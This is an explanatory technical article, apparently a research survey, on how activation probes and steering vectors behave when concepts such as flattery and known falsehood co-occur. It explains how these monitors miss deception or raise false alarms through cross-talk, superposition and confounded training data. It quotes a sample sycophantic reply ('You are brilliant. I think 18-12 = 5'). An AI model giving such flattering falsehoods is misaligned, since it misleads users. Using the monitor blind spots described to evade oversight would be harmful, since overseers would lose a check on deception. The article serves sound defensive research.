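# Do safety probes and steering vectors still work when several target concepts co-occur?

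## What are probes and steering vectors, and what does "several concepts at once" mean?

Probes and steering vectors work on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a conversation. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to score how strongly a concept, such as deception, flattery or harm, is present. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to the activations while the model writes, to strengthen or weaken a concept in the output.

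Probes matter for safety mainly because they can monitor a model with little extra computation. A company could have a second language model check every conversation for dangerous requests, but a checker as capable as the first model might double the computation needed. A probe reuses numbers that the first model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research on detecting cyberattack requests, which informed the probes Google DeepMind now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a probe as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a model that needs more computation.

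Real conversations mix concepts. People joke about crimes, and a model can say something false in a warm tone. Researchers still tend to train one probe per concept and treat the concepts as independent, which *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) lists as a limitation of the field. If a second concept interferes with a probe, a monitor that uses the probe may miss replies it was meant to catch or flag harmless ones.

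*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. In one example, a user writes that they believe 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model replies, "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5." This reply both flatters the user and states a falsehood. The paper keeps only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so ignorance can't explain the wrong answer. Here, "the model knows it is false" means only that the model gives the right answer under that neutral prompt. Flattery and known falsehood are two concepts, and a developer could build a probe and a steering vector for each.

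### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector of numbers for each one. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update back in, so that after layer ℓ the vector for a token is

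h_ℓ = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + … + u_ℓ

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and u_k is whatever layer k added. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and writes to it. The vector h_ℓ at a given token and layer is an activation.

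Each layer's attention mechanism copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at the final "5" can therefore carry information about the user's claim and the compliment as well as the digit itself. Whatever the model represents about flattery and falsehood at that point has to fit into a single vector.

Probes and steering vectors work to the extent that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts do correspond to directions. In its strong version, every activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, with weights that depend on the input. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for the weaker claim that some concepts correspond to directions, and substantial evidence that others do not.

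### Two ways of finding a direction

Both common methods start from labelled examples. To find a direction for known falsehood, a researcher runs the model on replies that state a known falsehood and on replies that don't, then records the activations at a chosen layer.

The difference of means is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

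It needs no training. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) notes that on paired data, the subtraction has the advantage of cancelling whatever the two members of a pair share. If two replies differ only in the last digit, the subtraction removes their common wording.

Logistic regression learns a direction w and an offset b together. It turns each activation into a probability, p = σ(w·h + b), where w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which for an example with label y (1 or 0) is

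−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This loss is small when p is close to the correct label and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong one. The learned w is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes.

The two directions can differ a good deal because logistic regression accounts for how much examples vary within each class. Suppose the class averages lie one unit apart along each of two axes, and examples within each class have a standard deviation of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The difference of means weights the axes equally. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the ideal logistic direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which here gives the first axis one ninth of the weight of the second. Giving the noisier axis less weight makes sense for classification, but less obviously for steering, which aims to move an activation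 from one class to the other. The best direction for detecting a concept therefore may not be the best one for steering.

### Reading and writing with a direction

To read a concept, a probe computes a score and compares it with a threshold τ:

s = w·h + b, with an alarm if s > τ

A reply contains many tokens, so the probe's designer must also choose how to combine them. Bajwa and Poesio compare taking the last token, averaging over tokens, and using an attention scheme that learns which tokens to weight. In the running example, averaging weights the compliment and the sum in proportion to their length, while the last token comes just after the wrong digit.

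To write a concept, a developer adds a steering vector v to the activation during generation:

h′ = h + αv

The steering strength α strengthens the concept when positive and weakens it when negative. The vector v can be a difference of means or the vector w from a trained probe. These vectors differ in length, so "strength 2" means little without a defined unit. Bajwa and Poesio rescale each direction so that α = 1 moves the average activation when the behaviour is absent exactly to the average when it is present.

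Steering methods also differ in how many examples they use and where they intervene. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) summarises the common ones. Activation Addition takes the difference between the activations of two prompts and adds it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages this difference over many pairs of prompts and adds the result at every position during generation. In both methods, the altered activations feed into all later layers. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention may change several features at once and may produce the desired behaviour through an unintended mechanism.

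### Why a good AUROC can go with a useless threshold

Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ Pr(s⁺ = s⁻)

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The formula doesn't include a threshold, but an operator has to pick one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) argues that a monitor can rank examples well and still be unusable at the false-alarm rate its operator can tolerate.

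Suppose, for example, that a probe scores 1,000 harmless replies and 100 known falsehoods. It scores 950 of the harmless replies below every falsehood and the other 50 above every falsehood, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. If the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless replies, or ten replies, the threshold has to sit among the scores of those top 50. Every falsehood scores below that threshold, so the probe catches none of them.

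A probe can also fail because a second concept shifts its scores. Suppose a falsehood probe gives every flattering reply three extra points, whether the reply is true or false. The AUROC on flattering replies alone doesn't change, because their ranking stays the same. But if the operator chose the threshold on plain replies, true flattering replies may now be flagged as false. The AUROC can also drop on a test set that pools flattering and plain replies, because some true flattering replies score higher than false plain ones. A reported AUROC therefore depends heavily on which negative examples the researcher included.

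Running more probes raises the chance of at least one false alarm, even when the concepts don't interfere with each other. Gao calculates that if a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The same calculation applies to ten single-concept probes scoring one reply, if their errors are independent.

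### Four situations that look alike

"Several concepts at once" can describe four different situations, and they call for different tests.

Concepts may be correlated in the training data. Suppose a researcher looks for a falsehood direction using true and false replies from sycophantic conversations, where most of the false replies open with a compliment and most of the true ones don't. The resulting direction can encode flattery as well as falsehood. This problem, called confounding, comes from how the tool was built and exists before the tool is applied to any new input.

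Concepts may also occur together at test time. For example, a falsehood probe may be applied to a reply that both flatters and misleads. Even if the probe's training data was perfectly balanced, the flattery can shift its falsehood score. This shift is called cross-talk. One possible source is superposition, in which the model represents more features in an activation than the activation has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap.

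Steering a single concept may have off-target effects. For example, a developer who subtracts the flattery vector to make a model less fawning may also raise or lower its rate of known falsehoods. Selectivity compares the size of the intended change with the size of the unintended ones.

Finally, a developer may steer several concepts together, for instance to reduce flattery and falsehood in one go:

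h′ = h + α_A v_A + α_B v_B

The two vectors can be applied at the same layer or at different ones. Bajwa and Poesio built an interface that steers two behaviours at once, each at its own block of layers. The effects of the two vectors are additive if their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

A tool can pass one of these tests and fail another. A confounded probe scores well when flattery and falsehood are correlated in the test set as they were in training, and makes errors only when one occurs without the other. Two steering vectors may each be selective alone, but their sum may push the activation so far from its normal range that the text degrades. A good probe score for known falsehood is little evidence that steering along the same direction would leave flattery unchanged.

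### The four-cell design and the interaction contrast

The basic way to study two concepts, A and B, is to vary them independently, which gives four cells: neither concept, A only, B only, and both. Vennemeyer and colleagues take a similar approach, varying the truth of the user's claim separately from the presence of praise in the reply. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) studies grammar and the attributes of entities with "four-corner groups", which change two factors while the surrounding context stays fixed.

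The table applies the design to the running example, where A is flattery and B is known falsehood. The numbers are invented scores for a falsehood probe with a threshold of 2.

| Cell | Reply | Scores if the effects add | Scores with an interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | I think 18 − 12 = 6. | −2 | −2 |
| Flattery only | You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 6. | −1 | −1 |
| Falsehood only | I think 18 − 12 = 5. | 3 | 3 |
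| Both | You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5. | 4 | 1 |

If the user always claims the answer is 5, true replies disagree with the user and false replies agree, so truth and agreement vary together. Making the user's claim match the reply in every cell holds agreement constant, but the prompt then varies with the reply.

Flattery alone raises the score by one point in both columns. If the effects add, the reply with both concepts should score 4. The interaction contrast measures the departure from that prediction:

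score(both) − score(A only) − score(B only) + score(neither)

This quantity is 4 + 1 − 3 − 2 = 0 in the additive column and 1 + 1 − 3 − 2 = −3 in the other column, where the probe catches the plain falsehood but misses the same falsehood when a compliment accompanies it. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for pairs of risk factors, as *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* describes.

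A probe can have a contrast of zero and still make errors. If flattery added five points instead of one, the four scores would be −2, 3, 3 and 8. The contrast would still be zero, but the probe would flag every honest compliment. Researchers therefore also need to report the difference between "flattery only" and "neither". The four scores alone don't show whether such a shift comes from confounding or from cross-talk. To find out, a researcher has to look at the training data or retrain the probe on data balanced across the same four cells.

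The contrast also depends on whether it is computed on raw scores or probabilities. For a linear probe, the offset b cancels, and the contrast on raw scores equals w multiplied by the same contrast of the activations. A nonzero value therefore means that the activations don't add along w. This no longer holds after σ turns the scores into probabilities. The additive scores in the table become roughly 0.12, 0.27, 0.95 and 0.98, whose contrast is about −0.12.

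For steering, the four cells are no vector, vector A, vector B and both vectors, and the outcome might be the share of replies that state a known falsehood. If each vector alone raises that share from 0% to 60%, additivity would require 120% with both. The share can't exceed 100%, so the contrast can be at most −20 percentage points, however well the two vectors combine inside the model. Weaker steering that keeps all four cells away from 0% and 100% makes the comparison easier to interpret.

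## Why would one concept disturb the reading of another?

A falsehood probe may give flattering replies higher scores because the model's directions for falsehood and flattery overlap, which causes cross-talk, or because the two concepts are confounded in the probe's training data. Rebalancing the training examples removes the confounding but doesn't change the overlap inside the model.

### Signal, cross-talk and residual

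Assume the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions plus a remainder:

h = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + r

Here f₁ is how strongly feature 1 is present, u₁ is its direction (with length 1), and so on for the other features, while r is whatever the sum leaves out. A feature can be any property that the model represents, including one that no researcher has named. Multiplying h by the direction w of a probe for feature 1 gives

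w·h = (w·u₁)f₁ + [(w·u₂)f₂ + (w·u₃)f₃ + …] + w·r

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls these three parts the signal, the cross-talk and the residual. The formula omits the probe's offset, which moves every score by the same amount.

Feature 2 adds to the cross-talk only if it is present and its direction overlaps with the probe's direction w. A probe may therefore overlap with hundreds of feature directions and do well on a test set in which those features never appear.

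The probe's designer can remove the cross-talk from one particular feature by tilting w away from it. If features A and B have directions with cosine c, the probe

w = (u_A − c·u_B) / (1 − c²)

scores 1 for A and 0 for B. The price is that w now has length 1/√(1 − c²), which makes the typical residual larger by the same factor: 1.15 for c = 0.5, and about 3 for c = 0.94. This remedy also runs out of room. In d dimensions, w can be perpendicular to at most d − 1 independent directions, and under superposition the model has more features than dimensions.

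### Three features in two dimensions

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. The directions of three features, A, B and C, lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. Each feature's probe uses that feature's direction.

| Features present | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
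| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A is alone, its probe reads 1 and the other two scores are negative, so a decoder that replaces negative scores with zero recovers the correct values. When A and B are both present, their probes each read 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore detect either feature alone but miss both when they occur together. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 fixes this, but no threshold works for the last row, where all three features are present. The three directions sum to zero, so the activation is identical to the one with no features, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

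The interaction contrast for A's probe is 0.5 − 1 − (−0.5) + 0 = 0, so cross-talk alone causes the miss. (A real model may also have interaction terms, which the weighted sum of features would leave in r.)

An even smaller example shows why ordinary testing can miss the problem. Shi and colleagues place two features in opposite directions along one axis, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Suppose each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other. A decoder that reads a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2 is right whenever at most one feature is present, and it explains about 99% of the variance in each. When both are present, h is zero, so the decoder always wrongly reports neither. But this happens in only one input in 10,000, so a random test set of a thousand inputs would usually contain no co-occurrences.

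### From two dimensions to thousands

Real activations have many more dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and typically has a size of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for d = 4,096. If k other features are present, each with strength 1, some raise the score and others lower it, so their contributions partly cancel. The total cross-talk is then typically about √(k/d). For k = 100 and d = 4,096, that is 0.16, compared with a signal of 1.

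How often cross-talk causes errors depends on k, the number of other features present. If the cross-talk is normally distributed and the threshold is 0.5, a typical cross-talk of 0.16 causes an error on roughly one input in 1,500. With 1,000 other features present, the typical cross-talk is 0.49 and the error rate is about 16%.

Arranging the directions more carefully wouldn't help much. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit, the Welch bound, on the largest overlap in any set of directions. For 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, this limit is about 0.015, almost the same as the typical overlap between random directions. If a hundred overlaps of that size all had the same sign, they would add up to 1.5, enough to overwhelm the signal.

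Ruling out such unlucky combinations requires a large width if the probe is linear. The survey reports a proof that a single linear map needs a width that grows almost with the square of k to read every combination of up to k features accurately. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the activation can work with a width roughly proportional to k. Linear probes take little compute partly because they skip that search. The proof concerns the worst combination, and accuracy on typical text can be much better.

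### Related concepts overlap far more than random ones

The estimate √(k/d) assumes random directions, but the directions of safety concepts are not random. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) builds difference-of-means vectors for 1,036 concepts chosen for their relevance to AI safety and alignment. For each concept, two language models wrote 1,000 stories that express it and 1,000 matched stories that express its opposite. The concept's vector is the difference between the average activations that the two sets of stories produce in other models.

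In Qwen3-8B, an open model whose activations have 4,096 entries, the vector for warmth (against coldness) has a cosine of 0.943 with the vector for empathy (against indifference), 0.887 with emotional availability, and 0.850 with care. Its median cosine with the other 1,035 concepts is 0.163, about ten times the typical value for random directions.

Concepts that a safety monitor would look for also have similar vectors. Automatic clustering grouped 45 of the vectors into a family that the researchers named "hiding & deflecting", which includes avoiding oversight, corporate secrecy, cover-ups and hidden triggers. The average cosine similarity within this family is 0.48 in Qwen3-8B, and 0.44 and 0.45 in models from two other developers. Random sets of the same size average about 0.07.

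Overlaps within a family mostly have the same sign, so they add up, whereas random overlaps would partly cancel. If three members of this family are present with strength 1 and each has a cosine of 0.48 with a fourth, the probe for the fourth reads 1.44 even when the fourth is absent. Three random directions would typically produce a reading of 0.03. A reply about a corporate cover-up could therefore trigger the probe for avoiding oversight even if it contains no such behavior.

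Many of the vectors also share a few broad components. Scherbakov and colleagues found that four components account for half of the total squared length of the 1,036 vectors in Qwen3-8B, and that 46 account for 90%. The largest accounts for 24% and runs roughly from bad to good, with exploitation towards one end and earning trust and collaboration towards the other. The average concept vector is closely aligned with this component and has a cosine of about 0.3 with a direction that separates five-star from one-star product reviews. Making a text more or less pleasant overall could therefore move the scores of many probes at once.

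These neighbours are still distinct directions. The researchers split each concept's stories in half, built a vector from each half, and used the difference between the two vectors to estimate the error in the concept's direction. Every concept was at least 2.4 times as far from its nearest neighbour as this error would explain. A designer could therefore build a warmth probe that ignores empathy, but because the two directions have a cosine of 0.943, the tilted probe would have about three times the residual. Scherbakov and colleagues treat a high reading as evidence for a concept rather than proof, because a nearby or correlated direction may have caused it.

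### When overlap helps

Cross-talk from empathy harms a warmth probe only when one occurs without the other. If they nearly always occur together, the overlap gives the probe extra evidence of warmth, and representing the two concepts close together may help the model.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this in a small network whose features they knew in advance. They cut Wikipedia text into passages and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each one. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and rebuilds it on the other side, to compress these lists of words. Its estimate for word i is

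f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σ(wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

where wᵢ is the word's direction in the narrow layer, the sum runs over all other words j, bᵢ is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term is the signal and the sum is the cross-talk.

In the standard account of superposition, training pushes the overlaps between concepts' directions towards zero or below, and the ReLU removes the remaining interference. Prieto and colleagues found that correlated words behave differently. The direction for "Christmas" lined up with the direction for "December", so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". When a passage mentioned all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancelled.

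Words related to the Beatles are a more extreme case. When "Beatles" appeared alone in the input, the network could barely reconstruct it. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the variance in whether the word appeared, because related words such as the band members' surnames helped it reconstruct "Beatles". It reconstructed the word better in 81% of the test passages that contained it than when the word appeared alone. A negative offset and the ReLU suppressed most false positives from passages that contained the surnames but not "Beatles".

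A narrow layer and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, both encourage this arrangement. Sharing directions among correlated words takes less total weight than giving each word a separate strong direction. Words clustered by topic in a layer 200 numbers wide. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 but returned with weight decay. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, which may help explain why related concepts cluster in them too, although a word-list autoencoder is far simpler than a language model.

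This arrangement carries a risk for probes. Prieto and colleagues note that the cross-talk helps less when a new input breaks the correlations in the training data. Suppose flattery usually accompanied insincerity in a language model's training text, and the model placed the two concepts close together. The overlap would help on typical text but mislead on a sincere compliment. Training a probe on perfectly balanced examples would not change where the model had placed the two concepts.

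### Do later layers correct the errors?

Interference would do less damage if the model removed it during computation. A model that computes with overlapping features has to stop small errors from building up across layers, so its later layers must respond to real features while ignoring small amounts of interference.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for signs of this in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They took an activation at an early layer, rotated it towards a chosen direction, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had little effect. For each direction, they recorded how far they had to rotate the activation before the effect crossed a threshold, then did the same for mixtures of two directions.

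Let x and y be the amounts of the two directions in a mixture, each divided by the amount that crosses the threshold on its own. The mixtures that only just cross the threshold then approximately satisfy

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p = 2, an equal mixture crosses the threshold at the same overall size as a single direction. If p is greater than 2, the mixture has to be larger to cross it, so the model is more sensitive to the single directions than to blends of them. Error correction predicts this pattern when the single directions are real features. A value of 2 wouldn't be enough, because the response would then depend on a quadratic formula with only as many independent terms as there are dimensions, and it couldn't be especially sensitive to more features than that.

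The median p was 2.3 for difference-of-means directions that represent concepts such as gender, sentiment and particular languages, and 2.02 for both random directions and differences between randomly paired activations. The gap is consistent but modest, since at p = 2.3 an equal mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a single direction to have the same effect. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, which corresponds to 12% to 15%. It fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the true features, so imprecise concept directions may partly explain the lower value of 2.3.

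Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the insensitivity to small changes could reflect general robustness instead of error correction. They also tested only pairs of directions with a cosine below 0.1, which excludes concepts with similar directions, such as warmth and empathy. Error correction also can't help a probe if it happens after the layer the probe reads, so the probe could confuse flattery with falsehood even if the model's final layers distinguish them.

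### How training data puts a second concept into a probe

Now suppose that the model stores the two concepts along perpendicular directions, so that geometry causes no trouble. Write the activation as

h = a·u + b·v + noise

where a is 1 if a reply states a known falsehood and 0 if it doesn't, and b is 1 if the reply flatters and 0 if it doesn't. (The letter b no longer stands for the probe's offset.) The directions u and v have length 1, and the noise averages zero in every group of replies.

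Let P(b|a) be the share of false replies that flatter, and P(b|not a) the share of true replies that do. The average activation is u + P(b|a)v over false replies and P(b|not a)v over true ones. The difference of means is therefore

w = u + [P(b|a) − P(b|not a)]v

If flattery is equally common among true and false replies, the bracket is zero and w is the pure falsehood direction, however common flattery is overall. Otherwise, w also includes some of the flattery direction.

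If the imbalance is strong, with flattery in 90% of false replies and 10% of true ones, then w = u + 0.8v. The average score is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 for false replies and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for true ones, so the threshold halfway between them is 0.9. A clean probe would use w = u with a threshold of 0.5.

| Reply | Score from the confounded probe (threshold 0.9) | Score from a clean probe (threshold 0.5) |
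|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Flattery only | 0.8 | 0 |
| Falsehood only | 1.0 | 1 |
| Both | 1.8 | 1 |

Without noise, the confounded probe still classifies all four kinds of reply correctly, but an honest compliment scores only 0.2 less than a plain lie. A slightly stronger compliment, with b = 1.2, would score 0.96 and raise a false alarm.

Suppose noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction. On replies that resemble the training data, the confounded probe is right 96% of the time and the clean probe 98%. On replies that contain only one of the two concepts, the confounded probe's accuracy falls to 62%, while the clean probe's stays at 98%.

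Overlapping directions make the problem worse. If δ is the bracket in the formula and c is the cosine between u and v, a falsehood-only reply scores (1 − δ)(1 − c) more than a flattery-only reply. With δ = 0.8, raising c from 0 to 0.5 shrinks this gap from 0.2 to 0.1. Because the two factors multiply, moderate values of δ and c together can shrink the gap as much as a high value of either alone.

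### Why mixed examples matter

Both the true and the false replies in the training data include some that flatter and some that don't, so activations within each class vary along v. Logistic regression gives less weight to directions that vary within each class, so it can do better here than the difference of means.

The rule Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), which is ideal for normally distributed classes and only approximate here, shows the size of the correction. Noise contributes a variance of 0.25² = 0.0625 along both axes. Flattery adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 along v in each class. Dividing each component of the difference of means by its variance and rescaling gives

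w = u + 0.8 × [0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.09)]v ≈ u + 0.33v

With a threshold halfway between the average scores for the two classes, this probe correctly classifies about 90% of the replies that contain only one of the concepts, up from 62%. Less noise would shrink the flattery component further.

The flattery component doesn't vanish, and it makes the probe slightly more accurate on data like the training data, where flattery helps to predict falsehood. On such data, this probe is right 98.5% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the clean probe. Choosing the probe with the highest accuracy on such data, as is usual, therefore means choosing one that uses flattery.

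If every false reply flatters and no true reply does, each example is either noise alone or u + v plus noise, and flattery adds no variation within either class. Both methods return u + v, which gives plain lies and honest compliments the same score. Other directions with the same combined overlap with u and v separate the class averages equally well, so the researcher can't tell from the training data which of them is the falsehood direction. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, but some replies with only one of the concepts present, or outside knowledge of the direction of v, would.

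### Accurate probes trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied how much real probes depend on such companion features. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 concepts such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each concept, they trained a standard probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that didn't. They then ran the probe on further images without the concept until it had wrongly flagged 50. Finally, they trained a second probe with these false positives as its positive examples, so none of its training images were labelled with the concept.

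The researchers tested both kinds of probe on equal numbers of images with and without the concept. The standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the probes built from false positives averaged 74%. Guessing would give 50%, so features that merely accompany a concept were enough to reproduce about three quarters of the standard probes' advantage over chance. Synthetic images that maximise the car probe's response contain vegetation and stretches of road, which suggests that these are some of the accompanying features.

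The directions of the two probes had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for probes for two different but related concepts, sink and toilet. The 0.62 is harder to interpret than the accuracy figures because the false positives were selected by the standard probe's score. A second probe trained on them would therefore resemble the standard probe to some extent, whatever caused the errors.

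The small training sets probably made the problem worse. Each of the 148 concepts was perfectly separable on its 100 training images, because the activations had far more dimensions than there were examples. A probe can then fit a training image of a car without a road by using quirks of that image, without learning that roads are irrelevant. Safety probes with few training examples face the same difficulty, although results from an image classifier can't show how large it is for language models.

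### Contamination by chance

A direction estimated from few examples can include other features by chance, even if they are uncorrelated with the target. Suppose each activation contains 100 background features of strength 1, drawn at random from many thousands of perpendicular ones, which together form a vector of length 10. Averaging over 400 examples shrinks the part that varies between examples to a length of about 0.5, so the difference between two such averages contains noise of length about 0.7. If the target feature is 0.5 stronger in one class than in the other, the difference of means has a cosine of only 0.58 with the target's true direction.

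Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, ran simulations of this kind to find out when steering vectors can be expected to work. They built artificial activations from a target feature and 20 to 120 randomly active background features, and computed a difference of means μ from 400 pairs in each setting. They then compared its cosine with the true direction, which they knew, to a signal-to-noise ratio that a researcher can calculate without knowing it:

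SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of the positive examples + total variance of the negative examples)

The rank correlation between this ratio and the cosine with the true direction was 0.91. The ratio was weakly related to the number of active background features (−0.33) and had almost no relation to the largest overlap between feature directions (−0.01). In six real language models and 38 datasets, steering was also more effective when the ratio was higher (correlation 0.76). Effectiveness here means how quickly the model's preference for the desired answer rose with steering strength.

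The ratio is a useful check for chance contamination, but it can't detect confounding, which the simulations didn't include. In the 90% versus 10% example, the flattery component lengthens the difference of means from 1 to 1.28. Flattery also varies less within each class than it would if half the replies in each class flattered. Both changes raise the ratio, so a researcher who relied on it would prefer the confounded dataset, even though the cosine between the difference of means and the true falsehood direction falls from 1 to 0.78.

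The stories of Scherbakov and colleagues show how many examples it takes to reduce chance contamination. With 8 stories for each side of a concept, the median AUROC on new stories was between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model, but two vectors built from separate sets of that size had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. The cosine rose above 0.9 with 128 stories per side and exceeded 0.99 with 500. A probe can therefore classify well while its direction still varies a lot from sample to sample. Agreement between the two vectors doesn't rule out confounding, because a companion concept that is common in all the stories goes into both vectors and makes them agree.

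### What matched examples leave open

Matched pairs remove many of these accompanying features. The two stories in each of Scherbakov and colleagues' pairs share a setting, cast and sequence of events, so these mostly cancel in the subtraction. The researchers warn that vectors from independently written texts can include differences in topic, tone and plot.

Matched stories still have to differ in whatever expresses the concept. The word "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. To check whether such words dominate the vectors, the researchers took ten concepts, replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns, and rebuilt the vectors. Eight of the ten rebuilt vectors had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the original, and the lowest was 0.78. The most distinctive words therefore explain little of most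 of these vectors.

Companion concepts are harder to remove than words. A story about a warm person will usually show that person being empathetic as well. Suppose warmth and empathy had perpendicular directions in the model, and that each was more common by a share δ in stories about the other than in stories about the other's opposite. The two difference-of-means vectors would be u + δv and v + δu, with a cosine of

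2δ / (1 + δ²)

With δ = 0.71, this equals 0.94, about the value Scherbakov and colleagues measured. Either correlated stories or the model's geometry could in principle produce the whole overlap on its own. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need stories about people who are warm but not empathetic and people who are empathetic but not warm.

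## Do deception probes still work when the model is also flattering, role-playing or joking?

Negation was an early test of whether a truth probe still works when a second concept changes, because truth and negation are relatively easy to separate. A statement can be true or false with or without a "not" in it. Warmth and empathy are harder to separate, because it is hard to write stories about people who are warm but not empathetic.

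### Truth and negation

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt truth probes designed by Azaria and Mitchell. They ran LLaMA 30b, an open model from Meta, on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, then trained small neural networks to classify the statements as true or false using the model's activations. Nearly all the statements were affirmative.

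On scientific facts, a topic absent from the training data, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. About half of these statements were true, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The probes did worse, which means they tended to get negated statements backwards.

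Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained this reversal with two directions. Let y be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

h = y·t_G + y·p·t_P

The general truth direction t_G is the same for all statements, but the product y·p flips the polarity-sensitive direction t_P when a statement contains a negation. True and false statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P if they are affirmative and along t_G − t_P if they are negated.

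A difference-of-means probe built from affirmative statements points along w = t_G + t_P. On negated statements, it scores true ones higher than false ones by

2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

If t_P is longer than t_G, this number is negative and the probe ranks negated statements backwards. In the invented example below, the two directions are perpendicular, with squared lengths of 1 for t_G and 1.4 for t_P.

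| Statement | Probe built from affirmative statements | Probe built from a balanced mix |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | 2.4 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | −2.4 | −1 |
| True, negated | −0.4 | 1 |
| False, negated | 0.4 | −1 |

When the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the t_P terms cancel and the probe points along t_G. The interaction contrast is zero for this balanced probe, compared with −5.6 for the probe in the middle column.

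The failure required both an interaction in the model and confounding in the training data. In the model, negation changes the direction that separates true from false. When every training statement is affirmative, the polarity p is always 1, so the truth label y always equals y·p.

Adding a few negations doesn't help much either. Levinstein and Herrmann retrained their probes with 550 negated statements about companies and the affirmative versions of the test facts, and accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. The negations made up about 3% of the training statements. For a difference of means, a share q of negated statements gives w = t_G + (1 − 2q)t_P, so 3% would leave t_P with 94% of its original weight. (Their probes were neural networks, so the formula is only a rough guide.)

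Bürger and colleagues built a detector that learns both the truth direction, t_G, and the polarity direction. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), it projects each activation onto the plane spanned by the two directions, then classifies the result. On 52 scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B wrote the lies itself, *Truth is Universal* reports 95% accuracy, against 79% for ordinary logistic regression. Bürger acknowledges that t_G may combine several features, in which case some other change of context could separate them, as negation separated truth from polarity.

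### Three explanations for a failed probe

A probe may miss a new kind of deception because its training data was confounded, because the model represents that kind of deception along a separate direction, or because the presence of a second concept changes how the model represents the same falsehood.

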